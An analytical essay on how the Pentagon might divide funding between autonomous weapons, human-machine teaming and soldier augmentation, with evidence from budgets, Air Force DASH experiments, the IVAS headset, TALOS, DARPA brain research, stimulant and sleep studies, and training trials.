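The competition argument starts with manufacturing. TRT Haber's *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth* reports that Hegseth described an unnamed rival, nearly equal to the United States, whose military build-up may be the largest in history. The article took him to mean China. He also said the United States could not simply copy Ukraine's drones because they contain so many Chinese parts. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, a $1 billion contest among drone makers, requires more American components in each round.

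At the Hudson Institute, Michael said China's leaders might let AI replace human judgment because they distrust their own officers after a series of corruption cases. If they did, American forces that waited for human approval could be at a disadvantage. Michael said facing an enemy who used AI with "reckless abandon" would naturally make the United States more willing to take risks.

The American lead is also small. Michael estimates that China is six months to a year behind in AI. Paul Scharre, writing for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), argues that the United States will not have the advantage in today's new military technologies that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. On this view, fielding autonomous systems early and in large numbers matters more than inventing them first.

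The worry about factories is well founded, given the supply chain, but research on autonomy will not produce American batteries or motors. The claim about Chinese commanders is a guess, as Michael's "might" suggests, and public budget figures cannot confirm or refute it. His remarks also support patience, since he said the American lead allows the Pentagon to adopt AI at a more reasonable pace for now. He added that the Pentagon would use AI very differently in a war over Taiwan. Elissa Slotkin, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that questioned him, objected to matching China's lack of rules, pointing out that the United States began arms control talks with the Soviet Union without trusting it.

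### What the Pentagon would give up

The $53.6 billion requested for drones through reconciliation now looks out of reach. In June, a reporter asked Michael what the Pentagon would do without the money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026) reports that he said it would make trade-offs against "exquisite weapons", Pentagon jargon for advanced weapons that are expensive and few in number. He sees the question as how many of them to give up to buy more cheap autonomous weapons.

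His reasoning is based on price. He told the Hudson audience that new cruise missiles would cost less than $500,000 each, compared with $2 million for an existing equivalent. Horowitz told Schneider (2026), in *EMERGENCY POD*, that the LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, costs less than $100,000 and can fly a couple of thousand kilometres. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* puts Russia's Lancet drones at $30,000 to $35,000 each and notes that they have often destroyed equipment worth millions. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, argues that existing land, sea and air forces are increasingly vulnerable to large numbers of accurate autonomous weapons (Hammes, in *We Can’t Buy Our Way Out*). If Hammes is right, even capable new crewed ships and aircraft are a poor investment.

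Michael still wants the big contractors to build stealth fighters, and Hegseth wants a mix of advanced weapons and large numbers of cheap ones, according to Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony*. The dispute is over how much funding to shift from expensive weapons to cheap ones. In September the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said that protecting its priorities would mean asking Congress to cut other programs or delay them until 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026).

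Research on people hardly enters this comparison, partly because cutting it would free so little money. Cancelling the Air Force's $123.5 million request for human effectiveness research would pay for about 1,200 LUCAS drones at $100,000 each. Such research is also a low priority. None of Michael's six critical technology areas is about human performance, and an Air Force official told the May hearing that a human performance laboratory ranked 11th on a list of unfunded priorities.

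At the same hearing, the Army said it had accepted risk in its own autonomy research because it expected to use commercial work, and the Air Force had accepted "near-term risk" in autonomous AI for aircraft that work together. So the Pentagon can put autonomous weapons first while leaving much of the research to companies. Michael's rule is that government laboratories should take on problems too difficult and uncertain for any business. DARPA's self-organising robots meet that test much better than another cheap attack drone, and some research on human performance might meet it too.

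### Failures that tests miss

Autonomous systems can fail in ways their makers did not expect. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error.

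Self-organising machines are even harder to test. Engineers can check how one robot responds to a lost signal, but the behaviour of 50 robots also depends on how they respond to one another and to an enemy trying to confuse them. Shawn Venditti of Lockheed Martin, who worked on a DARPA program for adaptive radar defences, told the Hudson Institute that finding ways to evaluate such a system was a central part of developing it. A software flaw can also affect every copy at once, whereas human pilots tend to make different mistakes.

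Supporters reply that the best way to find faults is to give soldiers equipment early and fix it quickly. One of the Army's rules for a new innovation program is that "speed is more important than perfection". This makes sense for a cheap drone that might miss an empty truck, but much less for one that might attack friendly troops. Michael accepts that different uses of autonomy carry different levels of risk, which is one reason he wants to revise the Pentagon's weapons policy. But the 2027 request would cut funding for independent operational testing, the work most likely to catch dangerous faults before the equipment is used in war.

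### Replicator's record

The Pentagon has tried to buy autonomous systems quickly before. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap systems within two years, but the program produced only hundreds. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* attributes the shortfall to unreliable hardware and supply problems, and reports that Pentagon leaders concluded that software mattered more than hardware. The article gives Replicator's goal as hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, but it seems to confuse Replicator with Drone Dominance.

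Supporters can point to better results since then. The Pentagon sent US forces in the Middle East more than 1,300 attack drones, 100 uncrewed vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Michael says the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has a stockpile of about 500,000.

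These figures show that the Pentagon can now buy equipment faster, but they are weak evidence of progress in autonomy. More than nine in ten of the systems sent to the Middle East were counter-drone equipment, and Michael did not say how many of the 500,000 drones can do anything without a pilot. Ukraine expects to build 8 million to 10 million drones this year. More money would help close that gap, but it would not by itself remove obstacles such as cultural inertia, bureaucracy and the difficulty of integrating new systems. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists these among eight obstacles to the Pentagon's plans for AI and drones.

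## The case for funding human-machine teams first

People who would fund teaming first think the Pentagon is buying machines faster than it is learning how people should work with them. They expect a well-designed team to do better than people or machines working alone, and they think researchers still know too little about how to design one. Some also see teaming as the best way to keep a responsible person involved in decisions to kill.

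### Centaurs

The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In 2016 he called the choice between people and automation a false one and recommended "centaur warfighting". Scharre (2015), in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming*, had taken the idea from centaur chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. For some years these teams beat both people and chess programs playing alone.

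Computers react quickly, aim precisely and handle large amounts of data, but they follow their programming even when it no longer makes sense. Scharre calls this weakness "brittleness" in Big Think's *Former Pentagon Official Has an Idea*. People are slower, but they can recognise a situation that the designers did not foresee.

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) describes one of Scharre's examples, C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Its radar and computer could find a shell and fire without help, but the rules keep a human in the loop to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. The computer does the part that is too fast for a human, while the operator might know, for example, that a friendly helicopter is about to land.

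Chess has since become a weaker example of the value of human-machine teams. In the U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast with Robert Sparrow, Scharre said chess programs were now so good that a human partner "just gets in the way". He still expects people to matter in war, which is far more complicated than chess and gives an enemy many more ways to cheat. But the centaur argument now needs evidence for each task, because a human may still help the machine with some military jobs, as in 1990s chess, but already hinder it in others.

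### What researchers don't know

The best-documented gap is in research on trust. According to CSET, only 18 of the 789 components related to autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of the 287 related to AI (about 4%) in the 2020 research budget included the word "trust".

People who trust a good machine too little lose its benefits, but trusting it too much can be deadly. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulation in which a robotic mule accompanied a squad of soldiers. Participants lost trust in the mule when it made mistakes and remained less confident in it even as its performance improved. In 2003, by contrast, American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces, and investigators partly blamed uncritical trust in automation.

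Counting mentions of "trust" is a crude way to measure research. Some of the 789 components probably involve no operator whose trust matters, and a study of how pilots divide their attention could be relevant without using the word. The count also covers only one budget, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed. Still, 18 mentions is very few, given that Konaev and colleagues found teaming to be a common theme across the military's autonomy and AI programs.

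They recommended more research under operational conditions and varying levels of stress, and joint work with allies. Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* gives a reason for working with allies. Trust in AI seems to vary by country, so one ally's commanders might follow a recommendation that another's ignore. The Pentagon has taken up at least part of the subject. Slides by Sablon (2025) list a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Calibrated trust matches a machine's reliability. For example, a soldier might rely on a target detector in clear desert air but doubt it in fog.

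The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review written for the US Air Force, sets out a much wider agenda. Its committee did not expect teams to outperform their members automatically. In its judgement, that would happen only if people could predict what the AI would do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its help and control it in time. The committee found large gaps in what researchers knew about each:

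- **Shared awareness.** People and software need the same picture of their surroundings, their goals and each other's tasks. The committee thought that maintaining it when a machine acts at high speed and a person only supervises would take new breakthroughs.
- **Transparency.** Showing operators what an AI is doing helps them when they have to step in. Researchers still need to learn what to show and when, without overloading people, especially if the AI keeps learning and changing.
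- **Training.** Crews practise together, but there was no established way to train people and AI as a unit.
- **Measures.** A fast operator and an accurate program can still make a poor team. Researchers needed better ways to score the team itself, including how well it reassigns tasks when conditions change.

The committee turned these and other gaps into 57 research objectives spread over 15 years. It says in the National Academies report that it could not fully rank them because all are important, which gives little guidance to an official who can fund only ten. *Human-AI Teaming*, Quandt's response to the report, proposes starting with a mathematical model of team performance, since the performance of the individual members does not determine it.

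### Experiments in Las Vegas

The Air Force has been running a series of teaming experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software developers work for about two weeks alongside battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. At the third event, in September 2025, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on tools that draw up plans of action, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. For example, a bomber might have several routes to a target, each with different risks and needs for refuelling or protection from air defences.

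The Air Force measured how long the plans took to produce and what share of them were viable and tactically valid. Its published figures compare plans by machines with plans by people. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist who works on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that human-machine teams would outperform either working alone. The comparison can't test her claim without scores for people using the software.

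MASH, a larger version in May 2026, covered three kinds of decision: identifying possible targets, matching forces to a problem and producing a plan. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported that the Air Force saw better teaming as well as faster decisions. The most specific measure in 商傳媒's *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, is the number of tasks a crew finished in an hour. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported in September 2026 that another DASH event also collected data on operators' workload. Workload matters because teaming can shift work instead of removing it. Konaev and colleagues cite research on Army convoys in which some trucks drove themselves and the remaining soldiers had more sensing and deciding to do.

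These experiments partly fill the gap in measures that the National Academies identified, and they give researchers a place to test teams. They do less to fill the other gaps. A crew can finish more tasks in an hour while misunderstanding the software, and two weeks is too short to show how trust changes over a year or whether people lose skills they no longer practise.

Speed can also produce more options than a person can review. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems produced and ranked more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody in a battle will read 300 plans, so an officer who chooses among the top three is relying on the software to have ranked the rest lower for good reasons.

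Supporters of teaming can point to a mismatch in the budget. Frost works in the Air Force's Human Effectiveness Directorate, and the 2027 request would cut human effectiveness research, among other areas.

### An advantage China might not copy

In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) doubt that better technology could offset China's numbers as it once offset the Soviet Union's, because China may match Western technology, replace its losses faster and fight closer to home. They look instead for an advantage in how armed forces use machines that both sides have. The paper is a joint work of RUSI, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit.

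In Ukraine, for example, Russian and Ukrainian forces have each made small changes to the GPS coordinates in the other's systems. Kaushal and colleagues say that the side that notices the errors early and compensates for them wins the engagement, and that noticing them depends on people. They think British and American forces should be good at this because those forces let junior personnel adapt and are harmed less by corruption and promotion for loyalty than authoritarian armies are.

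Kaushal and colleagues expect software to take over planning and supply work that now needs a large headquarters, so that a small unit cut off from its commanders could keep fighting. China's armed forces seem to want AI to help senior commanders control small units directly instead. Kaushal and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which approach will work better. Their evidence comes from three workshops, consultations with experts and existing literature, so the advantage they expect is still a hypothesis. Much of what they recommend, including large numbers of cheap machines to overwhelm enemy defences, would also please people who want to fund autonomy first.

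Proposals differ on what should come first. Kaushal and colleagues would start with command and intelligence software that helps people do existing jobs, and leave lethal, expendable machines to a second phase. They expect this order to meet less resistance. Navies, for example, accepted aircraft carriers partly because admirals thought the planes would spot targets for their battleships.

The obstacles Kaushal and colleagues list are mostly organisational. Companies that specialise in military AI may want profit margins of up to 25% of costs, well above what defence contracts usually provide, and defence ministries tend to insist on owning the intellectual property. Middle managers see it as their job to prevent failure. Even flying a drone at a British testing ground can require an elaborate permissions process. Pilot projects often succeed but never spread, data goes unused, secrecy rules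 hamper work with allies, and designers neglect the interface between person and machine. Kaushal and colleagues suggest setting an expected failure rate for some programs in advance and making officials do more paperwork to reject a proposal.

DASH addresses a few of these problems. Operators and developers work on the same floor. The government owns the software that connects competing companies' tools, so it can replace a supplier more easily.

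### Does teaming money buy accountability?

CSET's *Trusted Partners* says the US military pairs people with machines to use human judgement and to limit the risks of unchecked autonomy. If it achieves both aims, the same funding improves performance and accountability. For example, a display that shows why software labelled a vehicle a tank helps the operator decide whether to fire, and a record of that display helps investigators work out what the operator could have known.

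The funding could also have the opposite effect. A program might use better software to give one operator twice as many drones, leaving half as much attention for each. Kaushal and colleagues say teaming can be a stepping stone to greater autonomy, so research that begins with a person approving each attack may help produce a weapon that needs no approval. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University, warns that people can become "enmeshed" with the machines in their team and suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. An operator might feel this distress over a decision made mostly by the software.

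Teaming therefore buys accountability only when a program pays specifically for meaningful human control.

### Minotaurs

The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke expect machines to be in charge of many future teams. They compare these teams to the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body.

They first observe that AI has advanced faster at planning and calculation than robots have at handling objects or crossing rough ground. In Amazon's warehouses, software selects and locates items, and people fetch them. An artillery crew could end up working the same way, hauling and loading a gun while a computer chooses the targets. In the podcast, Sparrow imagined the one or two people left on a submarine greasing the engines and reloading torpedoes while the computer decides what to attack.

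A machine could end up in command without anyone officially putting it there. If a soldier's headset marks someone as a threat, using data from drones that the soldier can't see, ignoring the warning could endanger the whole squad. Automation bias makes the soldier even less likely to ignore it. Sparrow and Henschke think such advice would gradually acquire the force of an order. They suspect this has already happened with C-RAM, a gun Scharre had used as an example of a centaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule the computer.

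They think minotaurs would often win, and would save soldiers' lives by finding threats sooner and preventing friendly fire. But they worry that a machine that sends people to their deaths can't respect them as people, although they concede that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes. They also concede that the contrast between the two models is exaggerated, since an AI squad leader might answer to a human officer. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* likewise treats the models as suited to different tasks.

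In the podcast, Scharre mainly replied that armed forces choose how to use technology, and that people should perhaps keep some decisions even where machines decide better. He also thought the Pentagon was adopting AI slowly and that officers would protect their own jobs. Sparrow answered that this choice means little if an enemy hands command to AI and starts winning.

The Pentagon's 2027 request for autonomous systems has weakened Scharre's point about slowness. But Congress has not provided most of the money, and Sparrow has found that people become cautious when a choice is hard to reverse. He asked defence experts who said AI would outperform humans whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew, and few said they would.

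If Sparrow and Henschke are right, research on teams is still worth funding, but it needs to cover people who take direction from software as well as people who give it. The National Academies committee had already suggested studying AI as a team's coordinator or human-resource manager. Sparrow and Henschke say a country that refused to put soldiers under the command of machines would have to spend heavily on robots that can work for long periods in places such as forests and ruined cities. They warn that the software those robots need could also make AI a better commander.

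## The case for funding human augmentation, and what its programmes have delivered

Supporters of augmentation funding first point out that soldiers get tired, hungry, scared and confused, and that armed forces study their aircraft more closely than their people. British and German planners make this case most fully in the UK Ministry of Defence study. They see people as the weakest link in war, so they would treat each soldier as a "platform" with physical, psychological and social parts, and monitor soldiers as carefully as ships.

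Supporters of augmentation think drones strengthen the case for funding it. One person could direct far more force through uncrewed systems than with a rifle, but only with a much better connection between person and machine. Supporters also see augmentation as a way to keep people in charge. Missiles near the Earth can now cover a mile in a second, and supporters would rather make people faster than let software decide, as those who would fund autonomy first conclude it must. They value the judgement of people like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly distrusted a computer's warning of an American missile attack.

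Petrov is an awkward example because he did well by hesitating. The British campaign group Drone Wars objects in *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021) that remote and computerised warfare already erodes hesitation and empathy, and that augmentation could erode them further. Augmentation may also save little time. If an officer has 10 seconds to approve a shot at a hypersonic missile, a brain-computer interface might save the second it takes to press a button, but most of the time goes on working out whether the radar track is real, and nobody has built a device that speeds that up.

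China's interest in human augmentation makes the case for funding more urgent, though the public evidence is thinner than the warnings. In 2020 the American analyst Elsa Kania documented Chinese military writers' interest in brain science and biotechnology. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, citing "purported brain-control weaponry". CSET researchers reviewed Chinese papers on non-medical brain-computer interfaces in 2024 and judged the work on devices worn outside the skull comparable to that of other advanced countries. None of this establishes that China has augmented any soldiers. John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in December 2020 that China had tested biological enhancement on its troops, but he published no evidence. *TechWatch Live*, from the British defence contractor QinetiQ,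 says only that China is "actively exploring" such techniques.

The British and German study is a forecast based on scenarios to 2050. Whether funding now would produce better soldiers depends on what earlier programmes achieved.

### The IVAS headset

The US Army wanted to give the IVAS headset to more than 100,000 close-combat soldiers. In November 2018 it signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The headset would combine thermal and low-light vision, a compass, a shared map and the view through the soldier's rifle sight.

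In May and June 2022, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Soldiers also used the headset and their usual equipment on three live-fire ranges, by day and by night. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company was more successful in its missions with its usual equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. Soldiers complained that they could not tell friend from foe. Most had at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, eyestrain or neck strain. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Army Goggles Left US Soldiers With Nausea, Headaches in Test* (2022) adds that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort did so in under three hours.

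Three missions are too few to measure the size of the difference, and the soldiers knew their old goggles better. But testers had already found faults in the low-light sensors, display and field of vision of earlier versions, and those faults remained in IVAS 1.0. The shooting results are especially damaging for a device meant to make infantry more lethal.

Before the test, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that Army testers had surveyed soldiers and changed the headset in response, but that officials had never set a minimum level of acceptance. Without one, no survey result would require them to stop. The auditors thought the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a system soldiers did not want to use. According to Defense Daily, Christine Wormuth, then Secretary of the Army, told senators that this was "a bit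 of an over-characterization" and praised the Army's work with soldiers on the design. The field test that summer supported the auditors.

The Army still bought 5,000 headsets of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1. It did no operational testing of version 1.1, according to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). Soldiers will not use any of these headsets in combat. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimates the programme's cost at $1.8 billion in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). It says nearly 10,000 units will go into storage, though the Army may use some for tests. That works out at about $180,000 for each stored headset, including development costs.

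Accounts of the last version, 1.2, differ. An Army spokesperson said in Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them* that more than 400 prototypes had good enough low-light sensors and reliability but cost too much to make in quantity. GAO's auditors found that the version had not adequately addressed soldiers' complaints about its weight and performance in low light. An independent test might have settled the matter, but DOT&E reports that the Army cancelled the one planned for April 2025. That month the Army also let Microsoft transfer the contract to Anduril, a weapons company whose founder, Palmer Luckey, created the Oculus virtual-reality headset.

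The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, began with contracts of $195 million for Rivet and $159 million for Anduril. Taylor reports a third contract, worth $120.5 million, for Elbit America in March 2026. Rivet chose glasses instead of a helmet display, while Anduril's EagleEye design moves the battery from the head to the chest plate. By August Anduril had built hundreds of first-phase systems and tried some with the 75th Ranger Regiment, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*. Anduril's next version has a horizontal field of view almost 70% wider, and tests are due to start in early 2027. Anduril expects the Army might choose between the competing designs in 2028.

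### TALOS and the exoskeletons that followed

Special Operations Command, which runs America's commando units, began a more ambitious project in 2013. Its commander, Admiral William McRaven, asked companies and government laboratories for a suit that would improve its wearer's protection, performance and awareness, according to the US Army's *Special Operations Command leads development of 'Iron Man' suit* (2014). The command named it the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit (TALOS). Press accounts put the cost at about $80 million.

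Engineers had gone through about five versions of the TALOS suit by February 2017, when the command's head of acquisition promised a prototype for the following year. Magnuson (2017) reported him as saying that the prototype was never meant to do everything the command wanted. Two years later his successor, James Smith, told a conference that TALOS was "not ready for primetime in a close-combat environment", according to The National Interest, and the command ended the project. No published trial compared commandos in the suit with commandos in ordinary armour.

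Power was a basic problem. A motorised suit has to carry its armour, frame and batteries as well as the soldier. More armour needs stronger motors, which need bigger batteries, which add weight that the motors must lift. A vehicle has the same problem, but it can carry a large engine and doesn't have to climb or fit through tight spaces as a soldier does. Wavell Room's *Military Human Augmentation* (2025) still describes power as a fundamental challenge for military exoskeletons.

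The command kept some of the parts. Task & Purpose's *SOCOM’s Iron Man suit is officially dead* lists lightweight polyethylene armour, a suit that regulates the wearer's temperature and equipment for monitoring stress. Officials, who had an obvious reason to praise the research, told The Washington Times (2019) that it had produced invaluable technology. The team moved on to the "Hyper-Enabled Operator", an attempt to give commandos better information instead of more physical strength.

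Other researchers tested whether a machine could make a heavy pack easier to carry. In 2010 Army scientists at Natick, Massachusetts, reported that soldiers used considerably more oxygen carrying loads in a prototype leg exoskeleton than carrying the same loads without it. Harvard engineers, funded by DARPA, got better results with a softer suit of textiles and cables that pulls on the leg at the right moment in each step. In their 2016 experiment, seven people walking with a load of about 30% of their body weight used 7% less energy with the suit working than with it switched off and its weight removed.

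A saving of 7% would matter on a long march, but a treadmill is less demanding than a battlefield. Soldiers also crawl, kneel, jump ditches and lie down to shoot, and a cable that helps with walking may hinder those movements. According to Wavell Room, laboratory results on measures such as muscle activity and energy use have not yet translated convincingly into military usefulness. The British and German planners add that wearers might lose balance or coordination after taking an exoskeleton off.

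Companies have had trouble turning prototypes into equipment. Lockheed Martin received $6.9 million from the Army in 2018 to develop ONYX, a powered brace that helps the knees on stairs and slopes, but the Army has not made it standard equipment. Sarcos built a full-body powered suit for lifting heavy loads, attracted military interest, and then dropped its hardware in 2023 to focus on software. The more promising recent designs are less ambitious. Engineers at Vanderbilt University and the Army developed a three-pound elastic harness that takes strain off the lower back. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division tried it while handling ammunition, and about nine in ten thought it would help them. This was a much better reception than IVAS had, though the survey recorded soldiers' opinions and did not measure the work they did.

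### DARPA's work on the brain

DARPA has produced impressive results with brain-computer interfaces, nearly all of them in patients. Its Revolutionizing Prosthetics programme began in 2006 and cost more than $100 million. It funded a robotic arm that American regulators approved for amputees in 2014, as well as experiments in which surgeons placed electrodes in the brains of paralysed people. One volunteer, Jan Scheuermann, fed herself chocolate with a robot arm she controlled by thought. Another, Nathan Copeland, felt touch on a robot hand through signals sent into his brain.

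Scheuermann and Copeland both later controlled simulated aircraft, and DARPA officials presented this as a sign of what pilots might one day do. But neither of them could use an ordinary joystick. For a healthy pilot, the interface would have to outperform skilled hands by enough to justify brain surgery, and the experiments did not test whether it could.

Memory research has the same limitation. In the Restoring Active Memory programme, researchers worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded how cells in the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, fired when a patient remembered a picture correctly. They then stimulated the region with the same pattern while the patient tried to remember new pictures. In 2018 they reported that scores rose by about 35%. A second team stimulated a different part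 of the brain in 25 patients, but only when its software predicted that they were about to forget a word. Recall improved by 15%. Many people with epilepsy have impaired memory, so we can't tell from either result how much a healthy soldier would gain.

The evidence from healthy people is weaker. In one DARPA-backed experiment, volunteers learned to spot hidden threats in scenes from a military training game while a small current passed through their scalps. Those who received the full current improved by 27%, compared with 14% for those who received a twentieth of it. Later reviews of this kind of stimulation found inconsistent effects across many tasks. DARPA then tried stimulating nerves outside the brain, in a programme that aimed to make training at least 30% faster. In a 2020 experiment with 36 English speakers, mild stimulation at the ear improved learning of the easier Mandarin tones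 by about 13%, but did not help people who received it with the harder tones.

The most direct attempt to build a brain interface for healthy troops was the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme. DARPA chose six teams in 2019 and named controlling drone swarms as one possible use. It asked for a portable device that could read from and write to 16 separate points within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, with a delay of at most 50 milliseconds. Ordinary scalp electrodes fall far short of that resolution because the skull blurs together the signals of millions of cells.

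The teams tried light, ultrasound and magnetic fields. A group led by Rice University put heat-sensitive channels and iron particles into the brain cells of fruit flies, then used a magnetic field to warm the particles. The flies spread their wings within about half a second. A group at Johns Hopkins University detected tiny movements of brain tissue in rodents when the cells became active. These are advances in measuring and controlling brain cells, but no team has published a demonstration of the complete device in a healthy person. The term "nonsurgical" can also mislead, because the Rice method requires putting genes and metal particles in the brain, which a soldier might reasonably see as a larger step than putting on a helmet.

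### Stimulants and sleep

Drugs are the oldest form of augmentation in war. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that militaries have long used opioids and amphetamines. Researchers have also tested stimulants more thoroughly than any other kind of augmentation.

Nancy Wesensten and colleagues at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research kept 48 healthy adults awake for 85 hours. After 64 hours they gave each person a placebo, 600 milligrams of caffeine (roughly six cups of coffee), or one of two prescription drugs, dextroamphetamine or the wakefulness drug modafinil. All three drugs restored alertness and reaction speed, and at the doses used they were equally effective for about two to four hours. Results on planning and judgement were mixed, and people on dextroamphetamine did worse on some of those tasks.

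Harris Lieberman and colleagues gave caffeine or a placebo to 68 US Navy SEAL trainees who had gone without sleep for three days during "Hell Week". Doses of 200 or 300 milligrams improved vigilance and reaction time but had no effect on marksmanship.

Stimulants may also make people misjudge their own performance. In a Canadian experiment, sleep-deprived volunteers on modafinil overestimated how well they were doing. This matters for someone supervising weapons, who needs to know when to hand over to a colleague. The US Air Force has allowed some aircrew to take stimulants on long missions, and the practice drew public attention after the Tarnak Farm bombing of 2002.

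All these experiments gave drugs to sleep-deprived people, so they measured how far a drug could restore normal performance. This is optimisation in the British and German planners' terms, and it falls well short of the super-soldier of popular imagination. Attempts to find stronger drugs have disappointed. DARPA backed research on CX717, which improved the performance of sleep-deprived monkeys but did not help people on simulated night shifts.

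JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its 2008 report *Human Performance*. It considered brain implants, drugs and other possible enhancements, and concluded that lost sleep was the most immediate human factor in military effectiveness. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the group also warned that publicity and scientific papers about enhancement were easy to misread. Slate said the report debunked some fanciful ideas about augmenting the brain.

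In a thought experiment, JASON calculated that if an army's soldiers needed only 1.9 hours of sleep a night, as giraffes do, its casualty rate would fall by about half and an enemy would need about 40% more troops to compensate.

Both figures are easy to check roughly. A soldier who sleeps for eight hours a day is awake for 16 hours, while one who sleeps for 1.9 hours is awake for 22.1, or 1.38 times as long. The enemy would need 38% more people to have as many awake at any moment. The casualty figure fits Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War in which each side loses people in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at them. Fighting strength in this model grows with the square of numbers, so having 1.38 times as many people awake gives 1.9 times the strength, or nearly double.

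The calculation assumes that soldiers fight equally well for all 22 hours and never run short of ammunition, so it gives an upper limit on the benefit, which JASON did not expect anyone to reach. The group thought an enemy with a large sleep advantage would be a serious threat but was unlikely to appear. By the same reasoning, an army that lets its own soldiers go short of sleep gives its enemy part of that advantage.

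The US Department of Defense's *Study on Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Readiness* (2021) covers naps, "sleep banking" (getting extra sleep before a mission), caffeine and apps. According to Sleep Review, several of the studies behind it found that 64% of service members do not get enough sleep, compared with 28–37% of civilians, and the report said sleep loss may be the most important biological factor in combat readiness. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that the department was funding plenty of research on fatigue but that no one was clearly in charge of it.

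Some remedies cost almost nothing. At Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, Nita Lewis Miller and colleagues moved one group of Army recruits' sleeping hours from 8:30 p.m.–4:30 a.m. to 11 p.m.–7 a.m. The later hours suit the body clocks of people in their late teens and early twenties. The recruits spent the same time in bed but slept about half an hour longer each night. They were in better moods, and those who slept more during marksmanship training improved more at shooting. Fitness and drop-out rates did not change.

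### Ordinary training

Physical training is a useful comparison because researchers have tested it on whole battalions. Joseph Knapik and colleagues followed about 2,600 Army recruits through nine weeks of basic training. Half did the traditional programme and half a new one with more varied exercises and a more gradual build-up. The risk of an overuse injury that led to lost training time was about 1.5 times as high for men on the old programme, and 1.4 times as high for women. On the first attempt at the final fitness test, 80% of women on the new programme passed, against 70% on the old one. Among men the figures were 85% and 81%.

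Training can also provide some of the physical gains that engineers want from an exoskeleton. In the 1990s the Army's research institute at Natick put a group of women, mostly civilians, through 24 weeks of lifting, running and marching with packs. The share who could lift enough to qualify for the Army's heaviest jobs rose from 24% to 78%. Their average speed over two miles with a 75-pound pack rose from about 3.4 to 4.4 miles an hour.

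This result can't be compared directly with that of Harvard's suit, because the training study measured speed after six months and the suit study measured energy use on a single day. The women trained for 90 minutes a day, five days a week, many dropped out, and there was no control group. Even so, the training produced a large gain in a task that soldiers do, and it required no battery.

Ordinary measures can fail too. For years the American services gave recruits running shoes matched to the shape of their feet, believing this prevented injuries. Three large trials, with Army, Air Force and Marine recruits, found no benefit. This was a good outcome for a research budget because the question was clear, the trials used thousands of people, and the services learned, without spending $1.8 billion, that a plausible idea did not work.

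The Army now pays for coaches, physiotherapists, dietitians and sleep advice inside its brigades through its Holistic Health and Fitness programme. It has published favourable comparisons between brigades with these teams and those without. These comparisons are weaker evidence than Knapik's trial, because brigades that get new resources early may differ from the rest in other ways.

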